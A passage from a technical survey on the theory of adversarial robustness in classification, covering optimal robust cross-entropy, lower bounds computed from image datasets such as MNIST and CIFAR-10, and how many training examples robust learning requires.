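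Their dual can be read as choosing an upper bound on each input's loss under attack. A classifier can meet these bounds if, at every point z, some choice of class probabilities gives each label a loss no higher than the bound for any input with that label that can reach z. For a convex loss, a minimax theorem turns this into a condition on each conflict. For any weights on its inputs that add up to 1, the weighted average of their bounds must be at least the lowest average loss, under the same weights, that any choice of probabilities can achieve. The optimal robust loss is the smallest average bound that meets this condition.

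For cross-entropy, the lowest weighted average loss is the entropy of the weights, and the condition becomes very simple. If t_j is the level for input j and q_j = e^(−t_j), the q_j in each conflict must add up to at most 1. With a hard budget and finitely many inputs, the optimal robust cross-entropy is therefore

min −Σ p_j ln q_j, subject to Σ q_j ≤ 1 over every conflict

The constraints are the same as before, but the objective is now an average of ln q_j instead of an average of q_j. The constraints stay the same because, under either loss, the attacker does best by minimising the probability of the correct label.

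An optimal classifier at a point z gives label i the probability

f_i(z) = M_i(z) / Σ M_k(z)

where M_i(z) is the largest q_j among the inputs of class i that can reach z, or zero if there are none, and the sum runs over all classes. (Where no input can reach z, any answer will do.) In terms of the logarithms of M_i, this is the softmax function, which most networks use to turn scores into probabilities.

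With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only pairwise conflicts in the triangle, the best values are q_u = 0.6 and q_v = q_w = 0.4. Where u and v can meet, the classifier gives their labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and where v and w can meet, it gives ½ to each. If all three inputs can meet, the best values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Unlike the classifier with the lowest error rate, this one gives every input's correct label a positive probability, because a probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

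For the attacker, the barycentre problem changes in a similar way. Instead of requiring λ to cover every altered class, it penalises differences with a Kullback–Leibler term, and the optimal loss is

1 − min [ λ(X) + Σ KL(ν_i | λ) ]

For a fixed attack, the best λ is the sum of the altered classes. The expression then equals the average entropy of the label given the altered input. The attacker therefore chooses the changes that leave the most uncertainty about the label, measured by entropy instead of Bayes error.

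Bhagoji and colleagues had already derived bounds on cross-entropy for two classes in 2021. In 2023, Dai and colleagues noted that their set of achievable q_j can be used for any loss that decreases as the probability of the correct label rises. This covers cross-entropy with finitely many inputs. The 2025 paper adds continuous distributions, attackers who are penalized for changing the input, and losses that depend on the probabilities of all the classes, such as the quadratic loss.

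The six points on a line from the two-class theorem show how the two losses differ. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a chain of conflicts, and 5 and 9 have no conflicts. Several deterministic classifiers attain the optimal robust error of 1/3, but all of them have infinite cross-entropy because each assigns probability 1 to a wrong label somewhere. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.462, and because the logarithm is strictly concave, it is attained only when q_j = ½ for each of the four inputs in the chain.

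### Why an error bound is a poor guide to cross-entropy

Since −ln v is never less than 1 − v, the optimal robust error R\* is also a lower bound on the robust cross-entropy. This bound can never exceed 1, even though cross-entropy has no upper limit. Jensen's inequality gives a somewhat better bound of −ln(1 − R\*), because the average of −ln q_j is at least −ln of the average of q_j, and the average of q_j is at most 1 − R\*.

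| Example | R\* | −ln(1 − R\*) | Optimal cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, equal probabilities, pairs only | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Triangle, equal probabilities, all three | 0.667 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Triangle, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, pairs only | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| Triangle, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all three | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.898 |
| Six points on a line | 0.333 | 0.405 | 0.462 |
| Ten equally likely classes, all identical | 0.9 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

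The logarithmic conversion is exact only when every input is equally hard to classify. For the triangle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives the same value for both types of conflict, although the three-way conflict raises the optimal cross-entropy by a third. Under the three-way conflict, a network with a robust cross-entropy of 0.9 would be almost optimal, but it would seem far from a bound of 0.4 or 0.511.

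García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses between the two, for α from 0 up to but not including 1:

loss = (1 − v^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

At α = 0 the loss is 1 − v, the probability of an error, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the cross-entropy. The loss grows with α, so the optimal loss for any α below 1 is also a lower bound on cross-entropy. If the attacker can make four equally common classes identical, the bounds are 0.75 at α = 0 and 1.17 at α = 0.75, compared with an optimal cross-entropy of 1.39. Losses with α between 0 and 1 are useful when the cross-entropy problem is hard to solve, as it was at large ℓ∞ budgets in a test on images of four digits.

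They also compared the optimal classifiers on synthetic data, with 20 points from each of three normal distributions in the plane. At a budget of 1, the classifiers for cross-entropy and error rate gave similar probabilities to most points. The probabilities differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes, where the classifier for cross-entropy tended to give a point's own label more probability.

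## Bounds computed from image datasets and the gap to trained networks, 2019 to 2026

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but a dataset is a distribution with equal probability on each of its images. The pairing theorem for two classes and the linear program for more classes apply to it exactly. They give the lowest robust error any classifier can have on those images, which researchers can compare with the error of a trained network on the same images.

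### Two classes of images

Bhagoji and colleagues did this in 2019. Take k images from each of two classes and let β be the attacker's budget. The computation has three steps:

1. Compute the distance from every image of one class to every image of the other, which gives a table of k by k numbers.
2. Replace each distance by 0 if it is at most 2β and by 1 if it is larger. Images at most 2β apart conflict, because the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them.
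3. Use a standard assignment algorithm to pair the images one to one so that the total is as small as possible.

If M of the pairs conflict, the optimal robust error is M/(2k). With 2,000 images per class, the table has four million entries. If 600 pairs conflicted, the error would be 600/4,000 = 0.15. The halfway image is always valid because its pixel values are averages of valid ones.

The experiment used 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in three collections. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The attacks were limited in ℓ2 distance. For comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks on attacked images and then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. Without an attack, a small convolutional network was 99.9% accurate on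 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and an 18-layer residual network was 97% accurate on CIFAR-10.

The gap between the networks' error and the bound grew with the budget. Beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging, although the bound did not rule out better classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that at these budgets a large share of the attacked images lie close to the boundary between the classes.

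On CIFAR-10, conflicts between images can't explain why training failed. Dai and colleagues (2023) measured the distance from images to the nearest image of any other class. The average was 9.93 for cats and 10.05 for horses, so an attacker needs a budget of about 5 before a typical cat conflicts with an image of another class. Training failed at less than a third of that budget. Forcing every classifier down to guessing also takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. By this measure the photographs are better separated than the digits, yet they are far harder for networks to classify robustly.

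### Three classes and three-way conflicts

With three classes one also has to find the groups of three images that the attacker can turn into a single image. For an ℓ2 attack, this is possible exactly when some ball with a radius equal to the budget contains all three. Dai and colleagues compute the radius r of the sphere through a group of images from their distances alone:

r² = 1/(2s)

Here s is the sum of all entries of the inverse of the matrix of squared distances. For two images at distance d, the formula gives r = d/2, which is the threshold used above. For the equilateral triangle in the previous section, it gives r = 0.577. If a triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller ball with the longest side as its diameter contains all three images, so the three conflict together as soon as every pair conflicts.

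The main experiment used 1,000 training images per class, from the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST and from planes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10. The networks were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stability under attack. On CIFAR-10, their error under attack was barely below 0.6 at a budget where the optimal error was near 0. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 0.667. The gap between the networks' error and the optimal error was much larger than in the earlier two-class experiments.

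The networks made these errors on the images they were trained on. Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, but these helped only at the smallest budget they tested, 1. They also tried removing the images that even the optimal classifier gets wrong, which slightly increased the error. At a budget of 3, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.57 to 0.64. They leave open whether the networks can't represent a good enough classifier or whether training fails to find one.

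### Ten classes and faster methods

The exact linear program is too large when it covers all ten classes and the full training sets, so Dai and colleagues kept only conflicts of at most two, three or four images, which still gives a valid lower bound. They also tried a bound that takes less computation, found by solving each of the 45 two-class problems separately and combining the results. The running times for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 were as follows.

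| Method | Type of bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of two images | Lower | 188 seconds |
| Conflicts of up to three | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Conflicts of up to four | Lower | More than a day |
| 45 two-class problems, combined | Lower | 328 seconds |
| Random selection of images without conflicts | Upper | 192 seconds |

The combined two-class bound was much looser than the others. It corresponds to an attacker who must choose a pair of classes before seeing the image and reveal that pair to the classifier. For example, suppose three classes A, B and C have two images each, all equally likely. One image of A conflicts with an image of B, and the other conflicts with an image of C. The optimal robust error is 1/3, because each of the two conflicts forces an error on one image out of six. An attacker who must choose in advance between pairing A with B and pairing A with C can exploit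 only one of the conflicts, so the bound falls to 1/6.

The upper bound comes from a procedure that puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. No two of the kept images conflict, so some deterministic classifier is right on all of them under attack. An image with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and adding up these probabilities gives an accuracy that some classifier must reach. Dai and colleagues improved the result by favouring images that the linear program gives a high chance of being classified correctly.

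At small budgets, this upper bound nearly equaled the lower bounds, so the optimum for the dataset is known fairly accurately there. The upper bound rose sharply starting at a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, leaving a wide range of possible values for the optimum.

Conflicts among more than two images had surprisingly little effect on the bound. At a budget of 3, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, but including them did not change the bound. Let q_j be the probability that the classifier is right on image j under attack. With pairwise constraints alone, some optimal solution uses only the values 0, ½ and 1. In that solution, if three images all conflict with each other, their values add up to more than 1 only when all three equal ½. Few images have that value at small budgets, so adding the three-way constraints has almost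 no effect. In the experiments with three classes, the bounds with and without three-way constraints differed only once the error exceeded about 0.4.

García Trillos and García Trillos point to two later papers that looked for faster algorithms. García Trillos, Jacobs, Kim and Werenski (2024) worked with the multimarginal transport form and also limited how many classes can interact. Penka (2025) used genetic column generation. Column generation avoids listing all the conflicts by solving the attacker's problem with a small working set, checking whether another conflict would strengthen the attack, and if so adding it and solving again. The genetic version proposes new conflicts by altering ones already in use. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, because every set of weights that covers all the images describes a real attack.

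The Sinkhorn algorithm, another fast approach, adds an entropy term that makes transport problems easy to solve. Dai and colleagues point out that its answer is approximate and approaches the true value as that term shrinks.

### Cross-entropy on four digits

García Trillos and García Trillos computed bounds for the cross-entropy loss on 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. They used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and allowed conflicts among at most two or at most three classes. The dual problem has one unknown per image, whereas a direct search would have to consider every way of moving the images. Starting the solver near the solution for an easier loss also sped it up considerably.

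Allowing conflicts among three classes instead of two made little difference at small budgets. It must make a difference at large budgets, because the limit on the number of classes also limits the bound. If conflicts involve at most m classes, a classifier that is right with probability 1/m on every image satisfies all the constraints, so the lower bound on error cannot exceed 1 − 1/m.

| Largest conflict allowed | Highest possible bound on error | Highest possible bound on cross-entropy |
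|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Three classes | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| All four classes | 0.75 | 1.386 |

A bound computed from pairs is even looser for ten classes. It can never exceed 0.5, but an attacker who can make all the classes identical forces an error of 0.9.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound rose in steps because the largest pixel difference between two digits tends to take one of a few values.

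### Why the computed number tends to be too low

So far the bound has been a statement about fixed images. A designer usually cares about new images from the same source, and for them the computed number is too low on average. Let R\* be the optimal robust error for the source and R_n the optimum for a random sample of n images. A classifier that is optimal for the source has an average error of R\* on such samples. The sample's own optimum can only be lower, since it belongs to a classifier chosen after seeing the sample. Therefore

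E[R_n] ≤ R\*

The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how large the difference can be. With inputs from N(1,1) and N(−1,1) and a budget of 0.5, R\* is 0.309. If the sample has one input from each class, the two conflict with probability 0.223, and the expected optimal error on the sample is half of that, 0.111.

When inputs have many dimensions, the shortfall can persist even in large samples. Suppose inputs have 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, and both classes have the same distribution. No classifier can beat guessing, so R\* is ½ even without an attack. But in a sample of 2,000 inputs per class, the two closest inputs of different classes are about 73 apart. The computed bound is therefore zero until the budget reaches about 37, two thirds of the length of a typical input. Comparing a trained network with that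 bound would show a gap of 0.5 that no training method could close.

Images are far more regular than this noise, so their shortfall is presumably smaller, but nobody knows its size. Dai and colleagues provide some direct evidence with their results for the digits 1, 4 and 7, which they computed on the full training set (about 6,000 images per class), on 1,000 training images per class and on the test set.

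| Budget (ℓ2) | Optimal error, full training set | Optimal error, test set | Optimal error, 1,000 training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.49% | 1.93% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 7.73% | 8.77% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 21.81% | 22.83% |

The values for the smaller training sample and the test set are similar, as Dai and colleagues say, but both are lower than the value for the full training set at every budget. With the smaller training sample, the bound is less than half its full-set value at a budget of 2 and about 12% lower at 3.5. Nothing suggests that the bound has stopped rising at 6,000 images per class.

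The error is at least in the safe direction for a lower bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average error of one fixed classifier on n independent images exceeds its true error by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Applying this to a classifier that is optimal for the source shows that R_n − t is a valid lower bound on R\* with high confidence. For the full training set of three digits, t is about 0.009 at 95% confidence, so the value of 0.259 at a budget of 3.5 implies that R\* is at least about 0.25. The margin should be somewhat wider because MNIST contains many digits by the same writer, so the images are not fully independent. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works for a hard budget, but it gives no upper limit on R\*.

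At budgets this large, the images become ambiguous. When the budget is just large enough for two images to conflict, the attacker's only option is an even blend of them, and even a person might not be able to tell whether the blend shows a 4 or a 7.

### Limit theorems for the optimal risk

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for the optimum on a sample. In the first,

√n·(R_n − E[R_n]) tends to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var(g)

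where g is the solution of the dual transport problem for the source and plays the same role as the values q_j. Since g lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most ½. For 3,000 images, the standard error of the computed optimum is then at most about 0.009, so random variation between samples is a minor concern. But the theorem measures the variation around E[R_n], which may itself be well below R\*.

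The second theorem compares the sample with the source directly, but only after adding random noise to the inputs of both. Its interval therefore describes the optimal risk for noisy images. Noise can't lower the optimal risk, because a classifier for the original images could always add the noise itself, so the interval doesn't give a lower bound for the original images.

Both theorems also require the attacker to face a penalty that grows smoothly with the distance d moved, such as (d/ε)^p for some p above 1, instead of a hard budget ε. As p grows, this penalty approaches a hard budget. The dual solution must also be unique. For two classes, this follows from Kim and Kwon's uniqueness theorem, provided the optimal attack leaves some inputs unpaired. For more classes, the theorems assume uniqueness.

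Their three-point example from the previous section shows why the hard budget causes trouble. If the third input is 1/n too far away to meet the other two, the optimal risk is 1/3 for every n, but 2/3 in the limit. The optimal classifiers don't converge to the limit's optimal classifier either. At the point where all three inputs meet in the limit, the classifier for each n gives the third class probability 0, while the one for the limit gives it 1/3.

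This sequence is not a random sample. A large random sample from the limiting distribution would contain all three points in nearly equal numbers and give a risk close to 2/3. The example does rule out a general theorem that data close to the true distribution must have nearly the same optimal risk. Kim and Kwon show that the risk can jump up at the limit but not down. Small errors in the data can therefore hide conflicts and make the bound much too low.

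### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most work on robust image classifiers uses ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 1/255 is one step of the usual brightness scale. At these budgets, the bounds computed from datasets give almost no information. For the pairs of classes that Bhagoji and colleagues studied, the ℓ∞ bound on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times 8/255.

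The ℓ2 results lead to the same conclusion for all ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 8/255 moves the image by at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance. Dai and colleagues report an optimal error of 0 on the CIFAR-10 training set for an ℓ2 budget of 2, which covers all such changes. Some classifier is therefore right on all 50,000 training images under every ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. It is also right on all of them without an attack, so conflicts among these images don't force a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

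Trained networks are far from these bounds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 robust networks, all from 2024 or earlier, listed by RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Images and attack | Networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
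| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 networks in the first row with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Without an attack, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

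Smaller networks trained with less computation do much worse under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, in which a network can suddenly lose its robustness partway through. With a safeguard against this collapse, an 18-layer network averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack over four runs, 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method. Without the safeguard, about half the runs collapsed.

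All these accuracies can still fall, because a stronger attack may find failures that the tests missed. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that checking every permitted change to an image, which would rule out missed failures, is computationally intractable in general. Against an undefended ImageNet network, projected gradient descent needed a median of three steps per image to succeed. Testing a defended network takes much more computation, because the attack can need thousands of steps on some images, and nobody knows in advance which ones. On defended ImageNet networks, plain projected gradient descent usually gave results within one percentage point of those from the much more computationally demanding set of attacks that RobustBench uses. This agreement is reassuring, but both could miss the same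 failures.

The 75.28% is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and Sun's 2024 estimate that the limit for CIFAR-10 is 67.49%. Their figure was for certified accuracy at a smaller ℓ∞ budget, but a limit derived from the Bayes error should hold for the true robust accuracy of any classifier, and a larger budget can only lower it. Either AutoAttack misses failures on almost 8% of the images, or the estimate is too pessimistic. Their method models the distribution of photographs, and an error in that model can make the estimated limit too high or too low. A bound computed from conflicts between actual images needs no such model, but at 8/255 it allows 100% accuracy.

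## When the classifier must be learned from a sample, 2018 to 2026

Most of the lower bounds so far assume that the designer knows the data distribution P. If the designer has only a sample of n clean examples, proving that some of the extra error is unavoidable requires hard data distributions as well as an attack. The proofs use a family of distributions that call for different classifiers but produce similar samples. If there were only one fixed distribution, a learner could ignore its sample, always return the best classifier for that distribution, and reach the optimal robust error R\*. The proofs bound either the average error over a random member of the family or the error on the worst member.

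### One example without an attack, many with one

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally likely Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size about 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

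Without an attack, a single labelled example is enough for an error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Most of these weights are noise, but the noise points in a random direction, so it has little effect on the score of a new input. However, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in thousands of coordinates makes that sum large.

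Averaging n examples reduces the noise. For budgets ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the classifier built from the average has a robust error of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. For the lower bound, they drew θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. At a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

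The attack in this proof is again a translation of each class, so the attacker doesn't need to see which classifier the learner chose.

### The exact loss

Bhagoji and colleagues removed the gap between the two bounds by calculating the lowest possible expected error for every n. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is

θ̂ = (sum of y_i·x_i)/(n + σ²)

Given the sample, a new input of class y follows a normal distribution with mean yθ̂ and variance

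s² = σ²·(1 + 1/(n + σ²))

in each coordinate. The second term in the bracket is the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ. (The published proof omits it, which matters little when n + σ² is large.) Robust error is an average over inputs. A classifier's expected robust error, given the sample, is therefore its robust error on two *known* Gaussian classes with means θ̂ and −θ̂. The theorem for such classes then gives the answer:

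lowest expected robust error = E[ Q(D/s) ], where D² = Σ (max(|θ̂_i| − ε, 0))²

As with known classes, Q is the upper normal tail, the best weights are the coordinates of θ̂ reduced by up to ε, and the matching attack is a translation. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the result for every attack set covered by their theorem on known classes, replacing D with the corresponding distance.

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, so the attacker can change each coordinate by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation. A classifier that uses one example as its weights misclassifies about 6 in 100,000 inputs without an attack, but more than half under attack.

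| Training examples | Robust error of the plain average | Lowest expected robust error of any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |

A designer who knew θ would have almost no robust error, so nearly all the error in the last column comes from having too little data.

The formula also shows where the logarithm comes from. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues in effect counts only samples for which every coordinate of θ̂ is smaller than ε, so that D = 0 and the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable. The largest of d normal values is about √(2 log d) standard deviations, which puts log d in the bound's denominator. When a few coordinates exceed ε, the best learner can use those and ignore the rest, but at a fixed budget it still needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples before enough coordinates exceed ε. The lower bound therefore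 has the right order for random means, and the plain average needs more examples by a factor of log d because it gives weight to coordinates that the attacker can erase. With 100 million coordinates, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, the average needs 117 examples to get below 1% robust error, while the best learner needs 37.

### Binary inputs and unlabelled data

The number of examples needed for robustness depends strongly on the data. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Again, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more under attack. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than without an attack. In experiments on MNIST, whose digits are almost black-and-white, adding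 this rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained on attacked images fitted its training set almost perfectly, even under attack, but on new images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. The networks of Dai and colleagues failed on their own training images, but under much larger attacks. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that at small attack budgets the dataset may be too small. The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen well above 47%, so the 50,000 training images alone did not limit it to that figure.

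The lower bound concerns labelled examples. Three groups showed in 2019 that unlabelled data can replace the extra labelled examples, as Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) recount in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. In the Gaussian example, a classifier learned from one labelled input can label further inputs almost perfectly, and the learner can then average those inputs.

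### How fast the excess risk falls

Dan and colleagues asked how quickly a learner can approach R\* when both the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ are unknown. They measured excess risk over R\*. For known Gaussian classes, R\* = Q(α\*), where α\* is the distance from μ to the set of permitted changes. On the worst distribution with a given α\*, the smallest excess risk that a learner can guarantee is of order

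e^(−α\*²/2) · d/n

apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly in α\* than the exponential.

The published versions of the paper by Dan and colleagues appear to differ in the exponent. It is r²/2 in the abstract on the proceedings website but r²/8 throughout the full text of the conference paper. The full text defines r as 2α\*, the distance between the two shifted means, so r²/8 equals α\*²/2 and is correct. The abstract's exponent is correct only if r means α\* itself.

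The learner that attains this rate first estimates μ and Σ from the sample, then finds the attacker's best shift for those estimates and uses the linear classifier that would be best against that shift. Its excess risk falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n because the true best weights minimise the robust error, so a small mistake in the weights raises the error only in proportion to the square of the mistake.

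By contrast, the plain average approaches μ, which gives the optimal weights only when there is no attack. In one simulation with 50 coordinates, the first coordinate of μ is 1.1, the others are 0.1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. R\* is then 0.159, but the average's robust error approaches 0.199 as the sample grows. In the regime that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the classes are so far apart that this defect hardly matters.

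The lower bound uses the translation attack again. Any classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on the classes after the attacker's best shift, and R\* is the Bayes error of those shifted classes. The robust excess risk is therefore at least the ordinary excess risk on the shifted classes. Every Gaussian pair is the shifted version of some other pair, so Dan and colleagues could apply a known lower bound for ordinary classification to the robust problem.

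That comparison holds for a fixed classifier, but the printed proof doesn't account for where the sample comes from. The learner sees examples from the original classes, whose means are farther apart than the shifted ones and so can be easier to learn. The rate still holds because the family includes every covariance matrix, and when the noise and the means are both much larger than the attack budget, the shift barely changes the sample. But the attack also has little effect in that worst case, so the lower bound doesn't show how much an attack slows learning at a given noise level.

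### Learners confined to a given class

In the Gaussian problem the best classifier is linear, so a learner loses nothing by choosing only among linear classifiers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that restricting a learner to a given class can make robust learning impossible. A learner with this restriction is called proper, and an improper learner may return any classifier.

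Their construction uses 3m inputs for a sample size of m, so 300 inputs for m = 100. The attacker can move each input to many nearby points, and no point is near two inputs. The class contains one classifier for each set of 100 inputs chosen from the 300. That classifier outputs −1 at a single point near each chosen input and +1 everywhere else, including at the inputs themselves. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

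Now suppose the data are uniform on 200 of the inputs, all with label +1. The classifier whose −1 points lie near the other 100 inputs has no robust error. A proper learner sees at most 100 different inputs and must return a classifier with 100 weak spots. It can place them all near inputs it hasn't seen, but at least half of those inputs belong to the data, and the sample contains no information about which ones. If the 200 inputs are chosen at random, then on average at least 50 weak spots are near inputs that occur in the data, so the expected robust error is at least 50/200 = ¼. The learner's expected robust error must therefore be at least ¼ for some fixed choice of the 200 inputs. Combining such constructions for every m gives one class on which every proper learner fails at every sample size.

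Ordinary learning in this class is trivial because its VC dimension is at most 1. Each point that can be labeled −1 gets that label from only one classifier, so no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can also solve the robust problem above immediately by always answering +1. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, though their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with that dimension.

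In 2022 the same three researchers gave a learner that needs nearly the fewest possible examples for any class and attack, and a dimension that determines which classes are robustly learnable. They also showed that their 2019 method can be far from optimal, as can any learner that knows the attacker's options only around its training examples. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this line of results gives the number of examples needed to come close to the best robust error, but not the value of that error for a given distribution.

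### Ordinary errors and exposed inputs

If the distribution need not be Gaussian and the classifier can be any function, the shape of the decision boundary determines how much damage an attack does. In November 2026, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* gave matching upper and lower bounds for this setting under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε. Inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, and η(x) is the probability that input x has label +1. The benchmark is the ordinary Bayes error.

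For a classifier f, let E₀ be its ordinary excess risk over the Bayes error, and let E be its robust error minus the same Bayes error. Call an input exposed if f gives both answers within distance ε of it, and let B be the probability of an exposed input. Then

½(E₀ + B) ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B

for every classifier and every distribution.

One can check this separately at each input x. Let Δ = |η(x) − ½|. A single answer at x is wrong with probability at least ½ − Δ, and choosing the worse answer adds 2Δ to that minimum.

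- If x is not exposed, the attack changes nothing there. The input contributes 2Δ to both E and E₀ if f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, and otherwise nothing.
- If x is exposed, the attacker succeeds whatever the label is. The error probability rises to 1, so the input contributes 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ to E. Its contribution to E₀ + B is either 1 or 1 + 2Δ, which is never less than ½ + Δ and never more than twice as much.

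Averaging over inputs gives the inequality. In the earlier example with uniform inputs between −1 and 1 and label probabilities of ¼ and ¾, the classifier that switches at zero has E₀ = 0. At a budget of 0.2, a fifth of the inputs are exposed, and E = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Ignore a region or expose its border

The lower bound comes from small regions where the best label differs from the best label nearby. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed in one dimension, and an interval J of length at least ε contains two separate pieces, each of length at least ch for some constant c. Suppose also that η is at least ½ + ch^β on one piece and at most ½ − ch^β on the other. The designer has two options.

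If the classifier gives the same answer throughout J, it is wrong on one of the two pieces. At each point on that piece, the wrong answer raises the error probability by at least 2ch^β, so this adds at least 2c²h^(β+1) to the ordinary excess risk.

If the classifier gives both answers in J, its answer changes at some point b in J. The attacker can move every input within ε/4 of b across that change. Since J is at least ε long, the part of this neighbourhood inside J has length at least ε/4, even when b is at an end of J. The inputs the attacker can move across the change therefore have probability at least ε/4.

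Whatever the classifier does, the interval contributes at least

min(2c²h^(β+1), ε/4)

to E₀ + B. The contributions of separate intervals add up. In more dimensions one lets η depend on a single coordinate and applies the same argument along every line in that direction.

This argument holds even for a designer who knows η exactly, so no amount of data removes the loss. The two options incur about the same loss when h^(β+1) is of order ε, which makes the critical width h = ε^(1/(β+1)).

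### Smoothness, margin and the matching rates

Two properties of the distribution limit how many such regions there can be. The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β up to 1, η changes by at most a constant times t^β over a distance t, and larger β also restricts its derivatives. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have nearly tied labels, since the probability that η is within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. The theorem also assumes that the density of inputs is bounded above and away from zero, and that αβ is small enough for the boundary to cross the cube.

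In regions of width h, η is typically about h^β away from ½. Their total length can therefore be at most of order h^(αβ), which allows about h^(αβ−1) regions. If αβ < 1, this number grows as the regions shrink. At the critical width, each region adds about ε to the loss, for a total of about ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). For example, ignoring constant factors, if β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.0001, the critical width is 0.01, about ten regions fit, and the total loss is about 0.001.

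| Condition | Order of the attack's unavoidable cost |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | ε·log(e/ε) |
| αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1, or αβ > 1 | ε |

The logarithm in the second row comes from regions of many sizes. Their widths can be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, up to constants, and each of the roughly log(1/ε) sizes contributes about ε.

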